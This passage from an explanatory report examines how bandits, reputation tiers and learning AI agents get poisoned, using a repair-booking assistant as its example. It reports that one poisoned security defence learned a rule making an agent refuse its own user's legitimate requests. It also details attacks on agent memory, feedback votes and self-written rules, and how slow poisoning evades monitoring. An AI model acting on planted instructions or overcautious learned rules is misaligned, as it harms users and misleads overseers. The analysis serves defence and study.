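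The argument holds only if the first batch leaves A far enough behind that the bandit stops choosing it. Ten false complaints added to A's 200 reports leave its average at 0.57, still ahead of B, so A keeps collecting honest reports. The attacker then has to outpace those reports, which takes at least 19 false complaints per 100 jobs. A limit on how many reports can arrive at once can therefore protect a contractor with a long record, but it does little for one with a short record.

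### The film-rating test

Zeng and colleagues tested the attacks on ten films from a data set derived from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They used each film's average rating to set its probability of returning a reward of 1, and made the least popular film the target. Each run had a million rounds, including fake records, and they repeated it 20 times.

Both the all-at-once attack and the batched one led the UCB bandit to choose the target 99.68 percent of the time. In a comparison that added the same number of fake records, with the same values, at random times, the bandit chose the target 0.02 percent of the time.

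The comparison shows how much timing matters. The planned attack adds fake records to each of the other nine films when it has 346 ratings, so the bandit spends about 3,100 rounds on those films, or 0.31 percent of the million. Those rounds account for nearly all of the attack's shortfall from 100 percent, because the bandit never chose any of the nine again after the first fake records on it. Records added at random times mostly arrive much later, when the leading film may have hundreds of thousands of honest ratings and a few fake ones make no difference.

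The paper doesn't give the lowest fake rating it used, so the 99.68 percent may not carry over to a real rating form. By the paper's formula, if the target film had no more than 346 ratings, the other films' averages had to fall more than 0.6 below its average. If fake ratings could go no lower than 0, the target would have to average above 0.6, which seems high for the least popular of ten films.

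In a second simulation, against Thompson sampling, the attacker won 99.99 percent of a million rounds with an average of only 17.65 fake records. But at the simulation's settings, the formula produces fake rewards below about −1.7, while the arms' true averages ran from 0.45 to 0.9 with very little noise. A form that accepts only 0 or 1 would reject such records, so the 17.65 figure is a poor guide to how many false "not fixed" reports B would need.

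The attacker in these tests also reads the bandit's counts and averages to decide when to strike and how many records to add, whereas B would have to guess both from the jobs it receives. The bandit has no filter and no user identities, so it can't discount a new account or detect that one person has filed twenty complaints. These experiments don't test the bandit algorithms that tolerate some corrupted feedback.

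### Honest reports that arrive anyway

The attack is much weaker if honest reports on A keep coming when the assistant doesn't choose A, as when some tenants book A directly and report the result. Zeng and colleagues show that the attacker then has to outweigh these reports too. If the reports arrive at a steady rate, the number of fake records may have to grow in proportion to T rather than log T.

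Suppose ten tenants book A directly for every 100 jobs that the assistant assigns, and six of them report "fixed". B's friends must then add two false complaints per 100 jobs to hold the share of "fixed" reports at 0.50. Over a million jobs, they would need 20,000 false complaints. Without the direct bookings, a few hundred would keep A out.

The company can produce a similar effect by never ending its exploration. If it keeps giving 5 of every 100 jobs to whichever contractor looks worse, B's friends have to keep filing complaints for as long as they want A to look worse. This exploration leads to extra failed repairs even when nobody attacks, because some of those jobs go to a contractor who really is worse. With a gap of 0.10, it adds half a failed repair per 100 jobs on average. Using reports from tenants who book A themselves avoids these extra failures, but it helps only if B can't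 reach those tenants too.

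## How good and bad records move a trust tier

In a trust-tier system, a simple score for a contractor's record is

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

where good and bad are the numbers of good and bad outcomes so far. The added 1 and 2 start every newcomer at 0.5, so one lucky job can't produce a perfect score. (The formula gives the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is in the light of the record.)

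Suppose the letting company promotes a contractor to the top tier when its score reaches 0.95 and demotes it when the score falls below that. Contractor A fixes only 80 percent of its jobs, so it would never qualify if the score were based on tenants' "fixed" reports. But the tier determines whether anybody reads the invoices, so the score in this example is based on billing. A job counts as bad if the company records an overcharge, and as good otherwise.

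Eighteen good outcomes without a bad one are enough for promotion, since 19/20 is 0.95. After 1,000 good outcomes, a contractor can add 51 bad ones and keep its tier, with a score of 1,001/1,053, or 0.951. The 52nd takes it to 0.9497. In general, a contractor holds the tier as long as

good ≥ 18 + 19 × bad

It therefore takes 19 good outcomes to offset each bad one. Neither the order of the outcomes nor the value of the jobs affects the score, and an attacker can exploit both omissions.

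### Ways to exploit the record

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) sorts attacks into five classes. Self-promotion raises the attacker's own score, slandering lowers someone else's, and whitewashing lets an attacker escape the consequences of bad conduct. Orchestrated attacks combine several of these, and denial of service stops the system from calculating or delivering scores.

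The survey's discussion of whitewashing includes "traitors", who behave well until they have a good reputation and then abuse it. B could repair 37 taps at £50 each, bill every one correctly, and then send a padded £3,000 invoice for a boiler. Even if the company discovers the overcharge, B's score is 38/40, which is still 0.95. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this pattern in AI agents "last-mile betrayal", and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

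A better record also makes fraud more profitable. In the economic model in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), reputation brings in more work, which raises both the income from staying honest and the amount that one fraud can take. Suppose B earns 10 percent on honest work, could take 60 percent of a month's billing by fraud, and would need £500 to start again under a new name. At £1,000 of work a month, honesty earns £100 that month, and so does fraud after the £500 restart cost. At £10,000, fraud earns £5,500 and honesty £1,000. B would also lose future income by committing fraud, but that loss is small if a new firm can quickly build an equally good record.

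Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, measured how a good record on easy work can win an agent tasks that need a different skill. They used published results for 14 AI agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, to simulate a router that gives each task to the agent with the best estimated record in the relevant skill. The router also counted results from related skills, at one tenth weight. Xia and Wang then added an attacker with a perfect record in note-taking and no experience of phone tasks. The router gave it the phone tasks, and regret, defined here as the gap in true ability between the chosen agent and the best one, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

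A single success at note-taking was enough. The router's estimate is a weighted average, and an agent that has never tried a phone task has only borrowed results to average, so its estimate is 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. The discount cancels out even with one easy job, so limiting the number of easy jobs doesn't help. Ignoring borrowed results for agents with no direct experience stopped the attack, although Xia and Wang note that an attacker can get round this rule by attempting some of the target tasks. The letting company's score would resist an attack that used only one job, because the 1 and 2 added in its formula don't cancel. If tap repairs counted one tenth towards trust with boilers, B would need 180 clean ones to reach 0.95.

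Once promoted, B can also bill 19 jobs correctly, overcharge on the twentieth and repeat this indefinitely. Hoffman and colleagues describe a version called the oscillation attack, in which colluding identities form teams that take turns misbehaving. While one team misbehaves, the other builds its own reputation and slows the decline of the first team's reputation.

When its record is too bad to repair, B can register a new firm. A contractor with 1,000 good outcomes and 60 bad ones needs 158 more clean jobs to regain the top tier, but a newcomer needs only 18. Starting again is even more attractive if newcomers begin with full trust, as they do in *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for AI agents. Each agent starts with a trust score of 1.0 and cannot write if its score falls below 0.3. Each flagged item deducts 0.03 at first and less as the agent's history grows. A new agent is therefore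 blocked at its 27th flagged item, but one that still has full trust after 1,000 earlier signals can have nearly 290 items flagged before it is blocked. Starting agents with full trust is reasonable if the owner decides which ones may join, but strangers who could register new agents at will would regain full trust each time.

To improve B's record, B's friends can report small faults that they have invented. B bills each visit correctly and gains a good outcome, and the company pays for the visit. Fake praise costs far less in ERC-8004, a public registry on several blockchains where strangers can rate AI agents. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that one top rating could lift the median agent to an average of 90 out of 100, at a cost of $0.0027 to $0.055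 depending on the blockchain. An agent with a longer record needs more top ratings. For example, one with ten ratings that average 85 needs five ratings of 100 to reach 90.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for manipulation that had already happened. They flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers on the three blockchains as likely members of coordinated groups because their accounts shared an original source of funds. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. On the blockchain Base, removing the flagged feedback left 87 percent of rated agents with no ratings.

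More than 98 percent of the feedback on each blockchain had no payment record or link to a task. Requiring one would make fake praise more expensive, but attackers can fake the transaction too. *A Provenance-Aware Multi-Dimensional Reputation System For Online Rating Systems* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and Bertino, 2017) cites an investigation that found more than 11,000 online sellers posting about 219,000 fake purchases.

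False complaints can lower A's tier. If tenants who share the bill falsely dispute A's charges, and the company records each dispute as an overcharge, one dispute demotes A when it has just reached 18 good outcomes. With 100 good outcomes, it takes five. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a system that reacts strongly to bad reports punishes real misconduct quickly but also makes slander easier, and that no setting of the score avoids this trade-off.

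### How a tier feeds back on itself

Promotion changes the evidence that the company collects about a contractor. Suppose reviewers catch every overcharge on the invoices they check, while tenants notice only 4 percent of overcharges on invoices that nobody reviews. If B's invoices go unreviewed after its promotion and B overcharges on every job, the company records 4 bad outcomes and 96 good ones per 100 jobs. B's score settles near 0.96, and B can stay in the top tier indefinitely.

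If a contractor makes honest mistakes on 6 percent of its invoices and a reviewer reads every one, its score settles near 0.94, and the company's records make it look less trustworthy than B. If the company counts only reviewed invoices but reviews none from the top tier, B's score stops changing on the day of its promotion.

Some designs for AI agents strengthen the feedback loop by giving trusted agents more valuable work. In *AgentCity* (2026), good assessments raise an agent's reputation, which makes it eligible for higher-value missions, and these can raise its reputation again. An agent that gains an early lead dishonestly may therefore keep extending it.

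Reviewing everything would end this feedback, but review takes time and money. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied teams of language-model agents with a limited budget for checking one another's work. The agent that never learned to trust its teammates lost in every scenario with adversity, and 99 percent of its deaths in the game came from the penalty for indecision rather than misplaced trust. With a milder penalty, constant checking might have done better.

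### Repairs and what they cost

Five changes to the tier system would make these attacks harder, but each leaves gaps:

| Repair | Cheap jobs, then an expensive one | Alternating | New identity | Fake praise | False complaints | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight outcomes by value | Helps after the first fraud | Helps if the frauds are on large jobs | Slows rebuilding through small jobs | Makes small invented jobs count for less | Worse on large jobs | Small firms wait longer for promotion |
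| Discount old outcomes | Helps after the first fraud | Helps | Little effect | Attacker must keep renewing it | Worse, but the damage fades | Two close mistakes can cost an honest firm its tier |
| Demote faster than promote | Helps after the first fraud | Helps | Makes starting again more attractive | More praise needed to offset a fraud | Worse | Honest mistakes cost more |
| Review top-tier invoices at random | Small chance of catching one fraud | Helps | Catches repeated fraud under the new name | Little effect if the invoices are correct | Little effect unless reviewers check complaints | Staff time |
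| Limit exposure per source | Limits the loss | Limits the loss between reviews | Fails if each identity gets its own limit | Praise can't raise the limit | No effect on the score | Large honest invoices wait |

The company could weight outcomes by value, counting every £100 of billing as one outcome. B then needs £1,800 of clean billing for promotion, or 36 taps instead of 18. A padded £3,000 boiler invoice counts as 30 bad outcomes, and B keeps its tier only if it has £58,800 of clean billing, compared with £1,850 in the unweighted system. But a false dispute over a £3,000 boiler now does 60 times as much damage to an honest contractor as one over a £50 tap.

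Value weighting also takes effect only after the company has discovered an overcharge. The company could prevent the first overcharge by reviewing boiler invoices until a contractor has a good record with boilers. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for companies that use AI agents, also assigns trust by skill. A sales agent may assess potential customers on its own but only draft contract terms for a human. Legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions stay restricted no matter how much trust the agent has earned elsewhere.

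Discounting old outcomes limits how much credit a contractor can build up. Suppose the company multiplies both counts by 0.98 before adding each new outcome. The good count then never exceeds 50, so a contractor with a long clean record loses its tier at the second overcharge in a row instead of the 52nd. A patient attacker can overcharge on only one job in 49 without being demoted, compared with one in 20 before. The discount also erases bad conduct, so after two overcharges in a row, a contractor needs only 11 clean jobs to regain the tier. Two false complaints can demote A too, but only until it completes 11 clean jobs.

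When trust falls faster than it rises, each bad outcome counts for more than a good one. In *AgentCap* (2026), which controls what AI agents may do, a normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap between an agent's trust score and 1, and an anomalous outcome cuts the score by 30 percent. Three anomalies in a row lower a score of 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses permission to write after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third.

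A long record gives little protection under this rule. Even an agent with a perfect score would lose its permissions at most one anomaly later. Recovering from 0.56 to 0.8 takes 79 normal outcomes, so an attacker who alternates between good and bad behavior must behave well for much longer. *DynaTrust* (2026) also makes trust slow to gain and quick to lose by multiplying the effect of an unsafe act in a Beta-based score. If the letting company counted each overcharge ten times, 1,000 good outcomes would cover five overcharges instead of 51.

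A demotion rule that responds only to a sudden fall can miss a gradual one. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that lowers an agent's authority at once if its readiness score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, but raises it only after three high scores in a row. They compared this with a rule that requires three scores in a row for demotion as well as promotion. When the decline was sudden, agents had too much authority for an average of 0.8 of 20 intervals under the first rule and 9.8 under the second.

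The result reversed when Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5 to 20 intervals. The fast rule then left agents with too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 intervals, and the other rule for about 10. In almost every run, no single step was large enough to trigger demotion. The simulation used synthetic data and no actual AI agents. Shihab and colleagues suggest also demoting agents whose score falls below a set level, but they didn't test this. The letting company's rule already includes such a trigger, because B loses its tier when its score falls below 0.95, however slowly.

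*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) makes demotion automatic but requires a human check for promotion, with both evidence of competence in the skill and a recorded authorisation. A manager who has to approve B's promotion might notice that all 18 good outcomes came from tap repairs. To protect A from slander, the company could resume reviewing A's invoices after a complaint, but lower A's score only after somebody confirms the overcharge. False complaints would then delay A's payments without damaging its record.

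Random review keeps evidence coming in after promotion. Suppose the company reads 10 percent of top-tier invoices, chosen after the contractor has sent them, and counts only those in the score. If B has 1,000 good outcomes and then overcharges on every job, it sends about 520 padded invoices before reviewers find the 52 needed to demote it. If one confirmed overcharge is enough for demotion, the company has a 90 percent chance of catching B within 22 jobs. But a single padded boiler invoice still has a 90 percent chance of escaping review.

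The company could cover that case with a limit on exposure, allowing each contractor at most £1,000 in unreviewed payments, whatever its score. An invoice that would exceed the limit goes to a reviewer before payment. Once a reviewer checks a paid invoice, its amount stops counting toward the limit. B can then take no more than £1,000 between reviews. Ten firms under B's control could still take £10,000, so the limit has to apply to all of an owner's firms together or depend on something that new firms can't create for themselves.

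*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) takes the second approach in a payment system for AI agents. A payment goes through only if a chain of participants connects the buyer to the seller and each has extended enough trust to the next. Fake identities can vouch for one another, but this doesn't increase the trust that honest participants extend to them. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the fixed limit. An attacker can use up honest participants' limits with false complaints, but it must first pay honest sellers, and those payments cap how much it can use up.

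With limits like these, even honest contractors never earn a full exemption from review. A correct £3,000 boiler invoice from A still has to wait for a reviewer, even after 1,000 clean jobs.

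## Experiments on language models and agents that learn from use

The letting company can calculate how many false reports would change which contractor its bandit picks or promote B, because both systems keep one number per contractor and update it by a known rule. The same calculation isn't possible for a language model, since retraining on users' ratings changes millions of weights together, and an assistant that writes its own notes may record a general rule based on one visit. Most of the evidence on these systems comes from experiments in which researchers supply false votes or planted text and count how often the model then does what the attacker wants.

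### Votes from ordinary users

Hillel and colleagues describe a chatbot user who can vote only on what the model writes. If the model almost never makes the false claim she wants to promote, she has almost nothing to upvote, and if it nearly always makes the claim, her vote changes little. She therefore words her prompts so that the model makes a true and a false statement about equally often, and she upvotes the false one. GPT-5 made the false statement in 43 percent of tries with such prompts. At that rate, a user who voted only on false statements would need about 465 conversations to cast 200 upvotes.

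The researchers trained two open models, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, rather than GPT-5. Each has 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial chatbots. The main results are for Zephyr. The researchers created the attacker's voting record themselves and mixed it with ordinary feedback from a public data set, instead of collecting votes through a live service.

Most of the training used KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. For each vote, the training tries to reduce

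loss = 1 − σ(vote × β × (r − z))

where vote is +1 or −1 and σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term r compares, on a log scale, the answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the original model. The term z measures how far the model has drifted overall, and β, which was 0.1 here, controls how closely the method holds it to the original. An upvote pushes r up and so makes the answer more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on who voted or whether the answer is true.

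The results varied a great deal with the kind of false content and the kind of test:

| False content | Method | Poisoned examples | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, from 5% | Little or no effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 100 added to 10,000 clean ones | 73%, from 34% | Not reported |
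| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| An invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

Each multiple-choice question about the animal offered one true and one false statement, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. The rise from 5 to 51 percent means the votes removed the model's preference for the true statement without giving it a preference for the false one. The 65 percent figure comes from prompts that also contained the question the test would later ask. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an operator who checked only overall ability before releasing the retrained model would not have noticed anything wrong.

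The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. For the animal and the fake news, the model went back to its original answers in every mix of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40 percent of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16 percent of the model's answers contained the false content.

Insecure code was the exception, with the model switching off the check that confirms a program is connected to the right server in 60 percent of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can shift a model between behaviors it already has more easily than they can teach it new ones. If so, the repair assistant would be most vulnerable in choices such as which of two familiar contractors to recommend.

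DPO learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The paper is unclear about whether its 11 percent figure is the rate itself or the increase over the original model. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable to the one under KTO, but on either reading it is far smaller than the rise to 51 or 65 percent, so the choice of training method may matter more than they suggest.

### The number of false votes and their share

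The two fake-news results are the main evidence for Hillel and colleagues' conclusion that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. From the first result to the second, the poisoned share fell from 10 percent to about 1 percent and the number of poisoned examples halved, yet success fell only from 81 to 73 percent. The researchers suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while the honest votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

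This differs from the repair bandit, where every honest report about A directly offsets the false ones. Ten thousand honest votes on recipes and holiday plans contain no information about the stock market. An operator who hopes honest feedback will dilute an attack should therefore count only the honest votes on the attacked subject, which may be few even on a very large service. Because this experiment took its clean examples from a general data set, it doesn't show how many honest votes on the same subject would cancel the false ones.

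Hillel and colleagues cite a similar finding about training corpora by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*. An attacker who plants documents in a corpus writes the text that the model learns from, whereas a voter can only vote on what the model produces. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, the model picked the false claim in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93 percent of open-ended answers. With votes alone, the figures were 65 percent and almost zero. Both papers' results support counting poisoned items rather than calculating their share, but the number of documents that is enough to poison a corpus is a poor estimate of the number of votes needed to poison a model.

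### A defence that learns the wrong lesson

An agent that stores notes can learn without retraining, so a single episode may be enough to poison it. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested a defence called SED that learns from attacks. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model call writes a security rule, and the agent reads the relevant rules before later tasks.

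In a simulated Slack workspace, Noor and Jiang started the attack with a single injection, a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent came across it during an ordinary task and added the outsider. The judge correctly marked this as harmful. SED then tended to write a rule against adding anyone at all, when it should have written one against following such requests from untrusted content. As a result, the agent refused its own user's requests to add colleagues.

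B could attack the letting company in a similar way. It hides an instruction in an invoice telling the assistant to book a needless second visit, the assistant books it, and the company's defence detects the attack. If the assistant then learns to refuse second visits, B has lost one booking, but the change harms every contractor who does honest follow-up work. A, for example, can't come back to finish a job that needs a spare part.

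Noor and Jiang ran each condition ten times, with five legitimate membership requests per run. Without the poisoned episode, the agent completed all 50 requests. With it, the agent completed 18 and refused at least one request in every run. The unpoisoned agent had also learned from an attack, but one unrelated to membership, so the refusals came from the poisoned episode rather than from having learned any rule at all. In a second batch of ten poisoned runs, the agent completed 52 percent of requests, compared with 36 percent in the first, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

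The defence stopped all 60 later injection attempts, and the agent's performance on unrelated tasks stayed at 100 percent. A company that judged its defence by the attacks it blocked would therefore see no problem. Further poisoned episodes didn't broaden the rule. Ordinary use afterwards brought success on the legitimate tasks back to about 60 to 65 percent, but the rule stayed in memory. Testing new rules on legitimate requests before storing them recovers much, but not all, of the loss.

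More direct attacks on SED failed. Noor and Jiang planted forged evidence of harm, such as fake audit logs, in the agent's tool outputs, but the judge was right in all ten cases because it looked at what the agent had done. They also tried to bury a useful rule under many new ones, but SED looks up rules by relevance, so the useful rule still ranked high.

The poisoning attack works only if the agent follows the planted instructions, because otherwise the agent does nothing harmful for SED to learn from. The Nemotron model used in the main tests and gpt-oss-120b followed them in 28 of 32 screening attempts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 followed none in 16 attempts each. But the attacker needs only one success, and an injection that works one time in ten would still fail 16 times in a row in about 19 percent of such tests, if the attempts are independent.

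Resisting injections doesn't protect against the judge's own mistakes either. Noor and Jiang saw the judge mark harmless actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as harmful. SED can then learn a bad rule with no attacker involved. They didn't measure how often this happens. They also tested only this defence, with one model as judge and rule writer.

### One poisoned tool result

Yang and colleagues studied agents that store any kind of memory, not only security rules. At the letting company, the assistant might record a sentence planted on a parts supplier's web page in its notes as a company preference for B.

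The main test covered 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each sequence staying in one of these areas. The planted text appeared once, during the first task. The table shows what happened with five memory systems and the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Memory system | Stored at least part of the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Sequences with at least one such task |
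|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Four of the five systems stored the text nearly every time, so the share stored does not predict the damage well. Graphiti stored it as often as A-MEM, but its search returns short facts rather than whole records, and these often left out the planted instruction. Even when the text reached the agent, the agent acted on it in about a quarter of cases or fewer. Letta's figure is almost the same for tasks as for sequences, which suggests that the damage was concentrated in a minority of sequences, where the agent probably acted on the text repeatedly.

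Yang and colleagues then had another model improve the planted text by trial and error in a separate practice environment. The share of affected sequences rose to between 30 and 71 percent, depending on the memory system. An operator who tests only with a crude planted sentence will therefore underestimate the risk.

When an agent retrieves the false instruction and acts on it, the record of that task may include a copy of the instruction. With A-MEM, the agent retrieved at least one such copy in about 40 percent of the later tasks in which it retrieved the poison. The improved texts raised this to 63 percent. Deleting the original note would have left those copies in place.

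A fuller memory helped some systems more than others. The researchers first loaded each agent's memory with about 50 harmless conversations, then mixed tasks from all four areas. Letta, which had done badly in a similar test without the conversations, had no affected runs, while 45 percent of Memora's runs were still affected. Because the order changes once the memory fills up, a company choosing between memory systems would learn little from a test on an empty memory.

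### True experiences that teach a false rule

The attack in *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses no planted instruction that a filter could find. It targets agents that review a batch of past cases and write general rules from them. The attacker submits unusual cases whose solutions are correct but would fail on ordinary tasks, and warns that solving these cases any other way would have terrible consequences.

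Suppose B reports that a flat had no heating because of a cracked heat exchanger, that replacing the boiler was the right repair, and that a cheaper repair could have poisoned the tenant with carbon monoxide. An inspector would confirm all of this. But if the assistant concludes that it should replace the boiler whenever the heating fails, B will also sell boilers where a cheaper repair would have been safe and sufficient.

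In the paper's tests, learning from ordinary experience raised a GPT-4o agent's accuracy on school maths problems from 82.6 to 91.4 percent. Learning from the attacker's cases lowered it to 40.3 percent, far below the agent's score with no memory. Its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 87.1 to 42.9 percent. In a third test, where the agent chose among software tools, accuracy fell by only 11 points, but the agent took 2.9 steps per task instead of 1.2, which costs the operator money even when the answer is right.

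On the maths problems, the attack changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 59 percent of cases with the warning and 15 percent without it. Wang and colleagues think models trained to be cautious give too much weight to severe risks, however remote. Using a second model to check inputs and memories for errors and harmful content reduced the attack's success rate from 59 to 40 percent. With the same check, four rival attacks, which relied on planted instructions or false records, each had a success rate below 15 percent.

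Newer models helped against Noor and Jiang's injection but may not help here. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-4o mini. The score of an agent built on GPT-5.4 fell from 98.9 to 28.6 percent on the maths problems, though the agent also used different software, which may be part of the reason.

Ordinary cases in the same batch weakened the attack considerably. The attack was strongest when the attacker's cases made up the whole batch, and its effect was marginal when they made up a small share. The ordinary cases were evidence against the false rule because the attacker's method does not apply to them. Votes on unrelated subjects provide no such evidence, which would explain the apparent conflict with what Hillel and colleagues found about shares. Both results fit the idea that honest evidence protects a system only where it bears on the attacked question, though neither paper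 tested this directly.

The attack also assumes that the agent uses the same memory for everyone. If the assistant kept separate notes for each contractor and never combined them, B's boiler story could affect only B's jobs. But the company could then no longer apply lessons from one contractor to another.

### Records that are harmless one at a time

Suppose the repair assistant has stored two notes. The first allows a contractor to collect the spare key if the tenant agrees, and the second treats no reply within a day as agreement. A manager might approve either note on its own, but together they let B into the flat of any tenant who is on holiday.

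Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, showed that an attacker can deliberately build such combinations through tasks that each look innocent. They tried to weaken an agent's refusal of harmful requests and succeeded in 86 percent of attempts on average. Success was limited when they kept only a few of the resulting notes, and it rose steeply as the set became nearly complete. A reviewer who reads the notes one by one would have little reason to reject any.

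The attacker in this study could read the notes that the agent made from the attacker's own tasks, and used them to plan the next task. When the researchers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, the attack's average success rate in one set of tests fell from about 89 to 64 percent. Hiding the notes from outsiders might therefore help somewhat, but it wouldn't stop the attack.

In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used many contributions. They planted tasks, with reference answers they had chosen, among those an agent uses to write reusable instructions for itself. Choosing the answers gives the attacker more control than B has, since B can't decide how the company grades a repair. With 20 planted tasks, the agent showed the attacker's chosen behaviour in 79.6 percent of later tasks that contained a particular trigger. The success rate generally rose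 as the number of planted tasks increased from 1 to 40. Accuracy on tasks without the trigger fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average, so ordinary quality checks would probably have missed the change.

### Which attacks needed one contribution and which needed many

| Study | What the outsider supplied | How many | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor and Jiang | An instruction that the agent followed | One | Legitimate requests completed fell from 50 to 18 of 50 |
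| Yang and colleagues | Text in one tool result | One | The agent later acted on it in 15 to 46 percent of task sequences |
| Hillel and colleagues | Votes on the model's own answers | 100 to 200 in multiple-choice tests | False choices rose to between 51 and 81 percent under KTO |
| Wang and colleagues | True but unusual cases | A large share of a batch | Maths accuracy fell from 91 to 40 percent |
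| Yan and colleagues | Innocent-looking tasks | Several that work together | 86 percent of attempts got past refusals |
| Lin and colleagues | Practice tasks with reference answers | 20 | The hidden behaviour appeared in 80 percent of triggered tasks |

One contribution was enough when the system turned a single episode into a standing instruction, because no small learning rate limited its effect. A false "not fixed" report moves A's estimate by a few hundredths, whereas a note that forbids second visits applies in full from the next job. Limiting the number of reports per account would make the voting attack slower and more expensive, but it would not stop an attack that uses one invoice with hidden text.

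The count of one includes only contributions that worked. An attacker whose planted instructions usually fail may have to send hundreds, and the company can look for traces of the failures. The attacks that needed many contributions also leave many records, but a search for false statements or hidden instructions may find nothing wrong with them. B's boiler repair was correct, and each note about the spare key was reasonable.

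## Why slow poisoning is hard to detect, and which tests catch it

Suppose the letting company has grown, and contractor A now gets 400 reports a week, of which 240, or 60 percent, normally say "fixed". Some of A's tenants are friends of B, and they push that rate down by half a percentage point a week. In the first week, two tenants who would have answered "fixed" answer "not fixed". Four do so in the second week, and 40 in the twentieth. By then A's reported rate has fallen to 50 percent, although its work is as good as before.

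The rate also moves by chance. With 400 reports, its standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 400), or about 2.45 points. Two honest weeks can easily differ by several times the half point that the attack takes off. Whether the company notices anything in week 20 depends on its choice of comparison:

| Comparison for week 20 | Expected gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
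|---|---|---|---|
| The week before | 0.5 points | 3.5 points | 0.1 |
| The average of the four weeks before | 1.25 points | 2.7 points | 0.5 |
| A fixed baseline of 10,400 reports from before the attack | 10 points | 2.5 points | 4.0 |

Analysts usually investigate when a difference reaches two or three standard errors. The differences in the first two comparisons are far smaller than that, and they would still be too small in week 50, because the recent weeks decline along with the current one. A comparison with the half-year of reports from before the attack shows the decline clearly.

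### Why ordinary monitoring misses the fall

Each false report is plausible by itself. About 160 of A's tenants say "not fixed" in an ordinary week, and even in week 20, four out of five complaints about A are honest.

The decline also looks like ordinary drift. A manager who sees A slip by two points over a month can think of several innocent reasons, such as harder jobs in winter, and one of them will usually be right.

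A moving baseline makes this worse. If the company compares each week with the four before it, every poisoned week becomes part of the baseline for later weeks, so the expected gap stays at 1.25 points however far A has fallen.

Finally, the monitor may use the same poisoned reports as the assistant. For example, the company might check whether the assistant's estimates match what tenants say afterwards. In week 20, the assistant estimates that A succeeds about half the time and half of A's tenants report success, so the check finds nothing wrong. An inspector who turned on 50 taps would probably find a success rate closer to 60 percent.

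A single injection is easier to clean up than slow poisoning. Once somebody finds the hidden instruction in an invoice, they can delete it and look for copies. After 20 weeks of slow poisoning, A has 8,000 reports, including 3,620 "not fixed" reports, 420 of which are false. Even if the company were certain that somebody had pushed A's rate down, it might not know which 420 to remove and might have to go back to an older estimate.

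### Comparing with a fixed baseline

The comparison in the last row of the table takes five steps:

1. Choose a period whose reports the company has good reason to trust, ideally one in which inspectors confirmed a sample. Record the rate and the number of reports. For A, this is 60 percent of 10,400 reports, with a standard error of about half a point.
2. Each week, calculate the standard error of the gap between the new rate and the baseline. Square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root, which gives 2.5 points.
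3. Divide the gap by that figure.
4. Raise an alarm if A has fallen by more than a set number of standard errors, such as three.
5. Leave the baseline alone until somebody has checked the reason for changing it.

An alarm set at three standard errors triggers at a fall of 7.5 points, which the attack reaches in week 15. Random variation will probably trigger it sooner, with about a two in three chance of an alarm by week 12. This test gives a false alarm about once in 14 years. An alarm set at two standard errors would catch the attack earlier, but the company would get a false alarm nearly every year for each contractor it watches.

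The result depends on how well the company measured the baseline. If the baseline comes from only one week of 400 reports, the 10-point fall is 2.9 standard errors instead of 4.0. If B's friends were already complaining during the baseline period, the company will treat their complaints as normal.

### Adding up small shortfalls

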